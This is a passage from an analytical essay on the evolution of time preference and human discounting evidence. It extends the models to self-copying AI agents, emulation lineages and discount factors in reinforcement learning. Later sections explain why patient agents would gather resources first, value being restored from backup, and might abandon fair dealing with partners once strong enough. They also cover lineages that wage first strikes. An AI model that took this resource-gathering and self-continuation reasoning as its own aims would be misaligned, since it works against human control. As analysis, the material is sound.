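A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a U-shaped pattern. If the discount rate is 6 percent at 25, 3 percent at 50 and 6 percent at 75, a straight line fitted to the three points is flat. For studies that compare separate age groups, Bagaïni and colleagues used only the youngest and oldest adults, so they would have missed a dip in the middle. Their result is stronger evidence against a steady change with age than against a U.

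Individual studies also give conflicting results on how discounting changes with age. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* (Lu, Lu and Lu, 2022) found a U-shaped relation between age and discounting among 242 people in China. *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting* (Lu and Loeckenhoff, 2024) found that discounting fell with age among 461 Americans aged 18 to 96.

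Income complicates the comparison, because older people often have more money than younger ones. In *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2024) compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80. They found no difference in discounting between the age groups among those with household incomes above $80,000.

How discounting changes after age 50 matters most for the evolutionary explanation. Many theories predict that discounting falls with age, for instance because time seems to pass more quickly or because the brain responds less to rewards. Among the theories that Bagaïni and colleagues list, only the one based on mortality predicts a U-shaped curve, with discounting rising again in old age. If discounting does not rise then, that would be evidence against models in which people can benefit only themselves, but not against Rogers's model.

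### Twins and genomes

Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of a population's variation in patience that genetic differences account for. They compare identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variants that differ between people. If the correlation in discount rates is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, the simplest calculation doubles the difference and gives a heritability of 50 percent. The calculation assumes that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins do.

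Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, cite twin studies that estimate the heritability of discounting at 35 to 62 percent. They asked 134,935 American customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, all with mainly European ancestry, to make 27 choices between sooner and later sums. They then tested about 14 million genetic variants for a link with the answers. Eleven regions of the genome were significantly associated with discounting, each with a small effect. Common variants together account for about 10 percent of the variation in discounting.

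Deng, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children*, estimated a higher but much less certain heritability of 20 percent from 5,548 children aged 9 and 10. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 40 percent.

*Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* notes that heritability estimates from genomes are well below those from twins, a gap that geneticists call "missing heritability". Rare variants could explain some of the gap, and twin studies may also overstate heritability.

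Claims linking particular genes to discounting have replicated poorly. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* describes results on genes that affect dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, as largely inconsistent, mainly because the samples were too small. An earlier genome-wide study of 23,217 people linked discounting to one variant on the X chromosome. Thorpe and colleagues could not confirm the link in a sample more than five times as large and suspect it was a false positive.

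Some of the variants may not affect patience itself. Variants linked to steeper discounting also tend to be linked to less education (genetic correlation −0.57) and lower household income (−0.43). When Thorpe and colleagues removed the genetic variation that discounting shares with education, intelligence and executive function, no region of the genome remained significantly associated with discounting. Some of that loss comes from reduced statistical power, but the questionnaire may also partly measure skill with numbers or the effects of growing up in a better-off family.

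The same variants also tend to go with having a first child earlier. The models link patience to the timing of births, so they depend on an association of this kind. But the association disappeared after the same adjustment, and having a first child earlier doesn't necessarily mean having more descendants.

We can't infer from the heritability of patience whether selection set its average level. Almost everyone has two legs, and the rare differences in number come mostly from accidents, so leg number has a heritability near zero even though selection shaped it. Strong selection tends to remove genetic variation in a trait. The genetic variation that remains in patience suggests that selection on it has been weak, that different conditions favoured different levels, or that new mutations keep replacing the variation that selection removes.

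### Crop yields and long-term orientation

If patience passes from parents to children, genetically or otherwise, societies with different histories could now differ in how patient they are. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, trace some of today's differences to farming. Planting means giving up food and leisure now for a harvest months later. They argue that where this sacrifice brought a large harvest, patient people did better and others learned that waiting was worthwhile.

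Suppose one unit of food, planted in a field, yields 1.2 units in one valley and 1.6 in another. A family that plants only if it will get at least 1.5 units back leaves its field unplanted in the first valley and ends up 0.2 units behind its patient neighbours. In the second valley it plants, as they do, and loses nothing. A family that requires 1.7 units plants in neither valley, so it falls 0.2 units behind in the first and 0.6 in the second. The higher yield therefore increases the advantage of patience over extreme impatience but removes its advantage over moderate impatience.

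Galor and Özak compared land's potential crop yields before industrialisation with present-day "long-term orientation", a measure of how much a culture values future rewards, thrift and perseverance. Patient people might have settled on the best land, so they used the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Potatoes and maize raised potential yields much more in some Old World regions than in others, and earlier settlers could not have foreseen this. Regions whose potential yields rose more tend to have a stronger long-term orientation today. Galor and Özak also found links with saving, education, technology adoption and smoking.

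A Marginal Revolution blog post, *The agricultural origins of time preference* (2014), called an early version of Galor and Özak's paper "highly speculative". A more specific concern applies to all research that links modern outcomes to the distant past. Neighbouring regions resemble each other in climate, history and customs, so they don't provide independent evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies of this kind and found that artificial data with a similar geographical pattern often fitted the modern outcomes better than the historical causes did. This is a reason to want more evidence than a strong correlation, though it doesn't show that Galor and Özak are wrong.

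Galor and Özak's result would not establish genetic selection in any case, because they attribute the effect to selection, adaptation and learning together. Long-term orientation also isn't a discount rate, so it can't distinguish a rate of 2 percent from one of 4 percent. The result does bear on Hansson and Stuart's suggestion that harsh environments favoured saving, since Galor and Özak find more patience where crop yields were higher. Both claims could hold if winters were harsh and summer crops were good, but testing them would mean looking in different places.

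### Descendants of the rich in England

Gregory Clark (2007), in *A Farewell to Alms*, argued that selection for patience continued into recent centuries. He estimated from English wills of the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There wasn't room at the top for all the rich men's children, so many moved down the social scale and took their parents' habits with them. Clark thought patience and hard work had helped make the parents rich, and that these traits therefore spread, through culture or perhaps genes. He pointed out that the return on land and other safe investments in England fell from about 10 percent in the thirteenth century to 4 or 5 percent by the eighteenth.

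How fast this could work depends on heritability. The standard formula for the change in a trait per generation is

change = h² × S

where h² is heritability and S is how far the parents, counted once for each surviving child, differ from the average adult. Suppose they are 0.1 standard deviations more patient. Between 1250 and 1800 there were about 19 generations. If h² is 0.5, as in the twin studies, average patience rises by 0.95 standard deviations, which is a substantial change. If h² is 0.1, as common variants suggest, it rises by only 0.19. The value of S is a guess, because wills record wealth and children but not patience.

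In *Childlessness, celibacy and net fertility in pre-industrial England*, de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019) challenged the figures on children. The English elite had more children when they had any, but they were also more likely to stay single or childless. Once the calculation includes these people, the elite reproduced no faster than the lower classes, and the middle classes reproduced fastest. A version of Clark's argument could still work if the middle classes were also the most patient.

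The fall in interest rates is also weak evidence that people became more patient, because lenders accept lower rates when courts enforce contracts and rulers stop seizing property. Clark replied that medieval land was already a safe investment. But rates also fell in other parts of Europe, so an explanation based on English wills would require similar patterns of reproduction there.

Clark's account also conflicts with Rogers's. If patience was still increasing in 1700, it was not at an evolutionary equilibrium, and a formula that assumes equilibrium could not have predicted the interest rate of that period.

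### What would count against the models

A match between a predicted and a measured rate is weak evidence, because several mechanisms can produce the same number. Suppose researchers established that people discount at 4 percent. A constant ancestral population with 4 percent adult mortality would explain it, as would ordinary mortality of 2 percent with one crash per century, or Rogers's 2.4 percent with living standards that grow by 1.6 percent a year. Nobody knows ancestral birth and death rates well enough to choose between these explanations.

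Rogers argues that this ignorance has little effect on his prediction. He expects that average prehistoric rates fell within the range of modern populations that don't use birth control, and his results barely change across that range. The models based on adult mortality are more sensitive, since in a constant population an error of 2 percentage points in mortality shifts the predicted rate of time preference by 2 percentage points.

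A mismatch between predicted and measured rates isn't decisive either. A defender of the model can attribute a high measured rate to distrust or urgent need, and a difference between societies to a flexible discount rate that responds to local conditions. The models become testable when they make predictions whose failure couldn't be explained in these ways.

In the models of births, human birth rates limit the predicted discount rate to about 5 percent. Researchers could test this limit by offering food or other goods over several years to people who trust the offer, have enough to live on and expect their circumstances to stay the same. If those people still discounted at 15 percent, the models would need a further account of how a taste for food differs from the value of the births that food supports.

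Relatedness also predicts that, other things being equal, a mother who gives up food now should demand twice as high a return when the later food is for her daughter as when it is for herself. If a parent saved on the same terms for an adopted child as for a biological one, that would count against relatedness as the direct cause. However, adoptive parents may be unusually devoted, and an evolved attachment to any child one raises would produce the same behaviour.

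Selection should also make people less patient where adult mortality is high and more patient where newborn mortality is high. Surveys can't easily test this, because anyone who expects to die soon has a reason to spend now, regardless of how selection acted on their ancestors. *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability* points out that age is a poor guide to the risk of death in southern Africa, where HIV/AIDS is common, so it also considers people's health and chances of survival. This measures the effect of danger better, but it doesn't separate the effects of selection from people's responses to danger in their own lifetimes.

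Short-lived animals would allow a cleaner experiment. A biologist could keep some populations with high adult mortality and others with high newborn mortality for many generations, then raise their descendants in identical conditions and compare how readily they put off reproduction. If the populations had inherited variation for selection to act on but their descendants did not differ in the predicted direction, unknown ancestral death rates could not explain the result.

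## What the models imply for agents that copy themselves and do not age

Several terms in the models exist because people age and have children who are only half related to them. Those terms don't apply to a program that does not age and makes exact copies of itself, so part of the predicted discounting should disappear. The calculations below assume that an AI agent's patience passes from copy to copy and affects how many copies it leaves, which may not be true of any real agent.

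### Which terms remain

In Rogers's model, the trade-off between a benefit to a parent now and a later benefit to a child depends on their relatedness, their reproductive values and population growth. An exact copy has a relatedness of one, so the term ln 2/T disappears from his interest rate. If agents do not age, a copy on its 500th day of running can expect to leave as many further copies as on its first day. Parent and copy then have equal reproductive values whatever their ages, and population growth is the only one of the three factors that still affects the interest rate.

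Robson and Samuelson's equation for births becomes simpler too. If an agent makes x copies in every period of its life, then Φ = x + x/Φ + x/Φ² + …, so Φ = 1 + x. The agent should therefore discount its own later copies, relative to its own copies now, at about the rate it makes them.

| Source of discounting | In the human examples | In agents that copy exactly and do not age |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 2.4% a year | None |
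| Fewer births ahead | 8.0% a year from age 20 to 40, if only the woman herself can benefit | None |
| Population growth | About zero in prehistory | The rate at which the agents multiply |
| Death | 1 to 4% a year | The rate at which copies get deleted |
| Shared risk | 1.1 points a year, with one crash per century | Failures that hit many copies at once |

The discount rate for resources is also easier to derive from the rate for offspring in these agents. In the model by Robson and colleagues, an adult discounts food at the population growth rate plus her mortality rate, adjusted for how much an extra unit would help her newborns at each age. Hunter-gatherers produce more food each year until about 45. If their gifts to newborns rise as well, an extra unit helps less later, which makes young adults more impatient than growth and mortality alone would. An agent with the same income every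 day and the same number of copies to supply has no such reason for extra impatience, so it should discount computing time at the same rate as copies.

### A population that doubles every thirty days

Suppose each agent makes one copy of itself every thirty days and nobody deletes any. The growth rate is (ln 2)/30, or about 2.3 percent a day. An agent that puts off making a copy for thirty days has to make two to keep up. Over a year the population doubles about twelve times, so a benefit a year from now has to be about 4,600 times as large as one today to be worth the same.

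The agent can seem extremely impatient without disliking waiting at all. If it uses computing time today to start one copy, it will have 4,600 copies within a year. It would turn down a project that returned 1.5 percent a day because the same resources would give it only about 240 copies in that time.

A lineage that is impatient in the ordinary sense would use some of its resources on things that produce no copies. If this reduced its growth rate by a tenth, after a year it would be 43 percent as large as a lineage that put everything into growth. Selection can therefore favour agents that discount at 2.3 percent a day but never consume early for its own sake.

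At this growth rate, one program would have about 21 million copies after two years, and the hardware would eventually run out. The evolved discount rate should fall as growth slows, but agents selected during the boom might keep discounting at 2.3 percent a day after it ends. Agents that adjust would then outcompete them.

### A fixed number of copies

Suppose there is room for a fixed number of copies. Each day the operators delete 1 percent of them at random, and the remaining agents make enough copies to fill the gaps. The population does not grow, so no agent falls behind by waiting. But a copy has only a 74 percent chance of running for another thirty days, and a 2.6 percent chance of running for another year. It should therefore discount at 1 percent a day any benefit that only it can use, such as computing time reserved in its name.

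If every copy in the lineage can use the benefit, the lineage loses none of it when one copy is deleted. One unit of benefit in a year is worth as much to the lineage as one unit today, so the discount rate is zero. The next table adds a population that doubles every thirty days even though 1 percent of its copies are deleted each day.

| | Daily rate if one copy can benefit | Daily rate if the whole lineage can | Value now of one unit in 30 days |
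|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 1% deleted daily | 1.0% | 0 | 0.74 or 1 |
| Doubling every 30 days, no deletion | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.50 either way |
| Doubling every 30 days, 1% deleted daily | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.37 or 0.50 |

In the last row, the agents have to make copies at 3.3 percent a day to offset the deletions. If deletion rose to 2 percent a day and they kept copying at the same rate, growth would fall to 1.3 percent. The discount rate for benefits to the lineage would also fall to 1.3 percent, making the agents more patient on the lineage's behalf. The discount rate for one copy's own benefit would stay at 3.3 percent, as in Robson and Samuelson's result for human mortality.

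The zero in the first row depends on the lineage being able to keep other lineages away from its store. If outsiders fill a tenth of the gaps and share the store, Sozou's formula for neighbours applies, and the lineage should discount at 0.1 percent a day.

### Backups

Operators can restore a deleted copy from a backup. If they restore nine out of ten, the rate at which copies disappear for good falls from 1 percent a day to 0.1 percent. A one-unit benefit to one copy a year from now is then worth 0.69 units today instead of 0.026.

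This works only for benefits that the backup contains or that the restored copy can claim. The backup will include a skill the agent learned last month, but it may not include one learned an hour ago. The restored copy also cannot claim a reservation on a machine that someone else has since taken over.

Backups don't remove the discounting that comes from population growth. If the rest of the population doubles during the thirty days a file spends in storage, the file has lost half its value by the time it runs again. In a growing population, an agent should therefore care how soon someone restores it, as well as whether anyone does.

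### Copies that are not quite exact

Computers can copy files perfectly, but developers may retrain a copy for a new task, and agents that learn will change as they run. These changes matter for this calculation only if they alter the copy's inherited level of patience. If each copy keeps that level with probability r, the term ln 2/T becomes (−ln r)/T.

Small losses in copying matter for software because its generations are short. If agents copy themselves every thirty days and one copy in 500 loses the trait, the resulting term in the discount rate is 2.4 percent a year. The term is the same for human parents, who pass on only half of their genes every 28.9 years.

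The economist Robin Hanson (not Ingemar Hansson) concluded in a 1997 post, *Re: Evolved Preferences*, that selection on ideas that spread from person to person would favor even more impatience than selection on genes. He assumed that a future host had only a 10 percent chance of carrying the idea. With one transmission per human generation, the required return would be 8.0 percent a year.

If agents change gradually while they run, an agent's own future self may lose the trait as well. Saving resources for itself then has no advantage over saving them for a new copy. Operators could prevent the change by regularly restarting agents from the same saved file, but the agents would lose whatever they had learned since that file was made.

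### Retiring a whole version

Developers may also retire a version of a program and delete every copy at once. The effect on the discount rate depends on how widely the inherited trait has spread.

Suppose that many versions share the same level of patience, and that each has a 0.2 percent chance of being retired on any day. Losing a version affects the trait much as losing an individual would. A benefit that only one version can use should therefore be discounted at 0.2 percent a day. If only one copy can use it, the rate rises to 1.2 percent, because each copy also has a 1 percent chance of being deleted each day.

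If the trait exists in only one version, retirement ends it, so selection can't adjust the trait to the risk, as with human extinction.

Developers might also retire a version on a known date. Benefits keep their full value until that date, after which they are worth nothing unless a successor can use them. If the developers replace the version once a year, and each successor has a 90 percent chance of inheriting the trait, each replacement reduces the value of later benefits by a tenth.

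A shared failure that spares some copies can raise the discount rate more than independent deletions with the same average survival. Suppose a fault deletes 90 percent of the copies in every lineage once a year, on top of the usual loss of 1 percent a day. If numbers stay constant in the long run, the discount rate for one copy's own benefit is 1.6 percent a day. With independent deletions, it would be 1.3 percent.

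The same fault makes some kinds of saving more valuable. Suppose a lineage of 1,000 copies has a reserve that could start another 100. Using the reserve before the fault would increase the lineage by a tenth, but if the fault leaves only 100 copies, using it afterwards would double their number. This is a good reason to save the reserve until after the fault, if it can survive it.

### Hanson's argument about sex

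Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, a post to an internet mailing list, asked how competition would affect our descendants' values. He cited Blume and Easley's finding that investors who reproduce asexually evolve towards the least possible discounting. He also cited a discount rate of a factor of two per generation under sexual reproduction, which he thought fitted historic interest rates. He credited that rate to Hansson and Stuart, but it is Rogers's result.

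Hanson reasoned that sex has lasted partly because it lets creatures exchange information. Once we can exchange information in other ways, asexual lineages with longer horizons should outcompete sexual ones. He expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", agents that avoid unnecessary risks and update their beliefs correctly on the evidence.

Damien Sullivan, in *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), asked whether this applied to asexual creatures in general or only to immortal ones. Hanson thought the analysis was the same for both. He added that the models also predict growth "as fast as possible", which the patient creatures of science fiction lack. When Sullivan asked whether sex or mortality made the difference, Hanson answered in another post in the thread (1997) that it was sex. Selection does not act against dying to make room for something that carries the same selected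 traits.

The argument depends heavily on Rogers's figure, which Robson and Szentes rejected. It is also in tension with the finding by Robson and colleagues that asexual parents, who give more to their young and survive less well, can be less patient about their own later food. An agent that gave most of its computing time to new copies, and was more likely to be deleted as a result, would be in the same position, so it could be impatient about its own future even if it was very patient about its lineage's.

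### The reply from ageing

Hanson repeated the point about sex in his blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* (2018). A reader replied that ageing explains most discounting, since people save for their children because they will be too old to make much use of the savings themselves. The reader said that giving to children who are only half related might make some difference, but that ageing affects sexual and asexual creatures alike.

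We can separate the two causes by changing one at a time. Suppose that the population is constant, that accidents kill 1 percent of individuals a year, and that savers put each benefit wherever it is worth most to their genes. If some of the children or copies that savings are meant for die, the savings pass to the survivors.

| | Ages | Does not age |
|---|---|---|
| Children of two parents | 2.4% a year | 1% a year or less |
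| Exact copies | 0 | 0 |

A mother who ages has to accept the factor of one half because her daughter can use the savings and she can't. If she did not age, she could keep the savings for herself, and relatedness would hardly matter. If she aged but her children were exact copies of her, she could pass the savings on without losing anything. Either change alone removes most of the discounting, so Sullivan's question has no single answer.

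The claim that ageing affects discounting in the same way in all creatures is stronger when benefits can't pass between individuals. If only the woman herself can benefit, she discounts at 8.0 percent a year between the ages of 20 and 40, and she would do so even if her children were exact copies of her. Chu and colleagues also derive discount rates that vary with age from a model with only one sex. But the claim doesn't hold for all creatures, because an ageing asexual parent with young to feed can save for them without discounting the benefit.

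Agents that can be copied may age in some respects. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a future economy of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. He expects minds to become less flexible as they gain experience, so that after a few centuries of experience an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. A program can also become outdated without changing, because newer programs do the same work better. If the number of copies an agent made fell by 0.5 percent each day for this reason, its own daily discount rate would be half a percentage point higher.

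### Competition and long views

By 2018, Hanson no longer relied on sexual reproduction alone as an explanation. In *Long Legacies And Fights*, he asks why nations, firms and religions do not save more, since they can outlive their members. He thinks the best evidence that they neglect the future is that financial returns have long been higher than economic growth. If a fund could safely reinvest returns of 5 percent a year while the economy grew by 2 percent, its share of all wealth would double about every 23 years.

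Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still set the discount rate even though culture changes faster. People may be so bad at long-term planning that organisations have learned not to trust them with it. Or cultures may not yet have found good general methods for planning and for protecting savings from the people who manage them. Hanson leans towards the third. If he is right, exact copying would remove only part of the problem, because a perfectly patient agent could still plan badly and lose its savings.

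Hanson predicts in *Long Views Are Coming* (2018) that competition will eventually solve this. Animals plan over part of a chase, farmers learned to plan over a year, and modern organisations can make modest plans over a few years. If competition continues to favour those who can plan further ahead, they should come to dominate. He calls the time when this starts "Long View Day" and thinks we should try to bring it closer. Each firm or nation has its own reason to plan better, so nobody has to wait for a general agreement.

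The prediction is hard to test because it gives no date or discount rate. It also holds only if long-term planning benefits those who attempt it. Hanson himself cites evidence that large, slow projects usually cost more than they bring in, while quick experiments often succeed. Where that is true, competition will favour short plans until someone learns to make better long ones.

Brain emulations, or ems, would start with the time preference of the people they were copied from. In *The Age of Em*, the economy doubles every few weeks, and a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so it experiences about 2.7 years in one day. If the economy doubles every thirty days, it grows 2.3 percent a day, but only 0.8 percent per year of the em's experience.

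A fast em that kept a human rate of 2.4 percent per year of experience would discount at 6.6 percent per calendar day. That is nearly three times the growth rate, so selection would favour more patient ems. An em running at human speed would discount at 2.4 percent per calendar year. This may be why Hanson suggests in *Long Views Are Coming* that slower ems should make the long-term decisions.

### Lineages that accept deletion

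In the example with a fixed number of copies, the discount rate was zero for benefits that the whole lineage could use. This zero rate affects behaviour only if individual copies act for the lineage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour copies that do. His "superorganisms" are groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims.

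Hamilton's rule supports the same conclusion, because a copy with a relatedness of one should give way to another copy whenever the lineage gains overall. Shulman describes how a lineage could gain from this. It could save a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Wages in such an economy would fall to the cost of running a copy, so even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware.

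A copy that will run for only an hour can expect no later copies of its own. Nothing after that hour would matter to it if it cared only about itself, but if it cared about its whole lineage, it might not discount next year at all.

Shulman recognises that copies may not begin with this loyalty. A person might care about her own copies without caring about the other copies made from the same original at the same time as she was. But if she cares equally about two of her own copies, she will want them to care about each other, which gives her a reason to train them to do so. The lineage could keep copies from diverging by replacing each one after a limited time with a fresh copy from the same file.

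Loyalty of this kind would also allow restraint in copying. If an improved emulation copied itself without limit, wages would soon fall and the lineage would earn little from the improvement. Shulman expects a superorganism to limit its copying and keep its profits high to pay for further experiments. This patience may conflict with Hanson's prediction of growth as fast as possible, at least in the short run.

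In one of Shulman's examples, a superorganism destroys a rival in a first strike and loses 90 percent of its own members in the retaliation. He argues that this would be no worse for it than ordinary deletion, since it could replace the losses with the spoils of war. A lineage that doubled every thirty days would regain its former size in about 100 days, but a third lineage that stayed out of the war would have grown tenfold in that time. Selection acts on relative numbers, so the loss would be routine only if the victory brought in enough to make up for it.

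In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies with shared values can coordinate better but doubts that the gain outweighs the drawbacks. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. Constantly restarting them from one file would reduce innovation. He thinks contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

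If Hanson is right, copies might own their savings individually and discount them at the rate of deletion. A contract could remove the reason to discount. For example, 1,000 copies could agree that the savings of any deleted copy go to those still running. If 1 percent were deleted each day, a survivor's savings would grow by about 1 percent a day, which would exactly offset the risk of deletion. Copies that cared only about themselves would then save as if they did not discount, provided that someone enforced the contract.

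Shulman wrote about emulations, but in a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made a similar argument about intelligent software in general. Programs that did not begin as human minds would not start out with human impatience or a human attachment to survival.

### Patience without human values

A patient lineage need not care about anything we value. Shulman cites Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) for the worry that unrestrained competition could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. The calculation above shows how this might happen. A lineage that spent a tenth of its growth on music and conversation would fall to 43 percent of its rival's size within a year. Shulman adds that competition might force lineages to adopt changes that made them more productive but risked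 altering their values.

Hanson is more hopeful about long views because they would end our neglect of the distant future, including our tolerance of risks that could destroy it. He admits he is hesitant about creating powerful organisations with preferences unlike ours. But he thinks ruling them out could mean neglecting the future forever, if ordinary people continue to discount it.

The models support Bostrom's worry more directly than Hanson's hope. They predict how much a successful lineage will value its own later copies, but they don't cover the welfare of anyone else. Shulman's solution is for emulations to coordinate through a single authority strong enough to control the competition, which Bostrom calls a "singleton". Superorganisms might make this easier, because lineages could inspect one another with joint teams of trusted copies, but the same ability could also support a permanent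 dictatorship.

### Why patient agents may gather resources first

A longer horizon can change what an agent does first even if its final goal stays the same. Suppose an agent can either produce one unit of whatever it values each day, or spend 30 days getting more computing power and then produce two units a day. If it cares only about the next 40 days, it gets 40 units by starting at once and 20 by getting the computing power first. Over a year, it gets 365 units by starting at once and 670 by getting the computing power first. The two plans produce the same amount over 60 days.

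A discount rate has a similar effect. If the agent can continue indefinitely, gathering resources first is better as long as its discount rate is below (ln 2)/30, or 2.3 percent a day. An agent that discounts at 1 percent a day should therefore gather first, but one that discounts at 3.3 percent should not. If an agent did not discount at all and could keep doubling its output every thirty days, it would have no reason to stop gathering until further resources became less useful or harder to get.

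*Long Views Are Competitive*, another of Hanson's blog posts, makes the same point with people. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can ignore work and food and spend the day on art or love. Someone who cares about the next decade has to earn a living and compete for jobs. A country that wants to prosper for a century has to worry about its debts, its savings and how both compare with its rivals'.

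Patience alone does not determine how an agent will get its resources. Hanson notes that a person with a ten-year horizon needs to keep associates whom a person with a one-day horizon could freely betray. An agent that has to deal with the same partners for years therefore has a reason to trade with them fairly, but that reason weakens if the agent expects to become strong enough to do without them.

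## How discount factors are selected in reinforcement learning

In the last section, we supposed that an agent's patience passes from copy to copy and affects how many copies it leaves. Some reinforcement learning systems already work roughly like this. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get more of them. A discount factor sets how heavily later rewards count. A person usually picks its value, but an automatic process can also choose it by comparing results.

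### The discount factor as a horizon

A learner of this kind tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ is the discount factor (not the γ in the household spending formula). Only the next reward counts if γ is zero, and all rewards count equally if it is one.

A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) after discounting, and researchers often treat this number as the learner's horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99, 333 steps when γ is 0.997 and 10,000 steps when γ is 0.9999. For an agent that acts fifteen times a second, these horizons last about 7 seconds, 22 seconds and 11 minutes. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but they are discounted more heavily. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 percent of its value.

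A γ of 0.99 is mathematically equivalent to a 1 percent chance that the game will end at each step, which acts like a mortality rate. But designers choose γ partly to keep the sum of future rewards finite and partly to help the program learn, and rarely to match a real danger. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) note in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that a γ below one often gives better results even on problems where long-term rewards clearly matter, especially early in training.

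### Why a shorter horizon can score better

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is part of the true objective, which is used to score the agent. The guidance discount factor is used by the agent to plan. If the agent knew exactly how its actions affected the world, it would score best by using the same value for both, but it usually has to estimate those effects from limited data.

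Suppose action A gives 2 points more immediate reward than action B. Both actions lead to equally good situations, but a few lucky samples make the agent believe that B leads to one that gives 0.1 points more per step. With γ at 0.99, that imaginary advantage is worth 9.9 points, so the agent chooses B and loses 2 points. With γ at 0.9, it is worth only 0.9 points, so the agent chooses A. But if B's advantage were real, the agent with γ at 0.9 would still choose A and lose 7.9 points by the true objective.

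The best guidance discount factor depends on how much data the agent has. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small sample. When γ is zero, the best policy is to take the largest immediate reward in every situation. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on what the actions lead to. With ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and at a high enough γ at least 256 could be best. With more candidates, a poor one is more likely to look best by chance.

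They also prove an upper limit on how much the agent can lose. The limit is the sum of two terms. One is

(γₑ − γ) ÷ ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) × the largest possible reward

where γₑ is the evaluation discount factor. It falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The other term covers errors in the estimates, which grow with γ and shrink with more data. The limit is too loose to pick a value of γ in practice. If γₑ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the term above is already 90 times the largest reward, when no agent could earn more than 100 times that reward in total. It also ignores most of the structure of the particular problem.

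Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten situations and two actions each, and scored the agent's plans with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. The agent planned from 5 to 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. On average, the best guidance discount factor for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. An agent that planned with the evaluation factor of 0.99 did worse.

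As with the blue jays' short-sighted rule, a learner that acts impatiently may be serving a patient objective as well as its knowledge allows.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a way to choose γ automatically. They divided the data into three parts, planned with two, and checked the plan against the third, repeating this for each candidate γ. With this method, the agent performed nearly as well as it did with the best fixed γ for each amount of data, whereas no single fixed γ did well across all amounts.

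### Adjusting γ by its effect on learning

Testing each candidate γ in its own training run takes a lot of computing. Xu and colleagues instead adjust γ while a single agent is learning. The agent updates on one batch of experience using its current γ. The algorithm then evaluates the updated agent on another batch and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have produced a better update. It moves γ a little in that direction and repeats. Researchers call this calculation a meta-gradient because it uses the slope, or gradient, of one learning process with respect to the settings of another.

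The measurement on the second batch needs a separate discount factor, γ′, which a person chooses and keeps fixed. Learning therefore happens at two levels, with the inner learner improving its behaviour according to γ and the outer process improving γ according to γ′.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games. The following table gives median scores across all the games, where 0 percent matches random play and 100 percent matches a human player. Play started from positions that human players had reached.

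| | Fixed γ | Learned γ, with γ′ at the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144% | 233% |
| 0.995 | 212% | 268% |

Learning γ helped in both cases. The learned γ scored 89 points higher than a fixed 0.99, but raising the fixed value to 0.995 gained 68 points by itself. When games started with a random number of idle moves instead, the learned γ beat a fixed 0.995 by only 18 points.

The learner also had to receive the current γ as an input. Without it, estimates made for one horizon became wrong when γ changed, and the median score was 183 percent, worse than the 212 percent for a fixed γ of 0.995.

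In a smaller experiment, the program had to predict the total reward along a chain of ten states. Odd-numbered states gave a small, reliable reward of 0.1, and even-numbered states gave random rewards that averaged zero. The outer objective did not favour early rewards, since γ′ was one. The outer process still learned a high γ for the reliable states and a low γ for the noisy ones, because the low values shut out noise.

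The outer process that selects γ can count rewards far into the future but evaluate γ over only a few learning updates. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that methods of this type usually consider just one update, although some later versions that consider several do better. A γ that produces more progress in the next update can therefore be selected even if it slows learning later.

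### Choosing among several horizons

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of γ as a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, as the great tits described earlier did.

Agent57 has 32 options, each combining a value of γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999, with a different amount of extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bandit algorithm picks an option at the start of each game, and the agent keeps it until the game ends. The algorithm then records the game's total score, without discounting or the extra reward. It more often picks options that have scored well recently, but continues to try the others.

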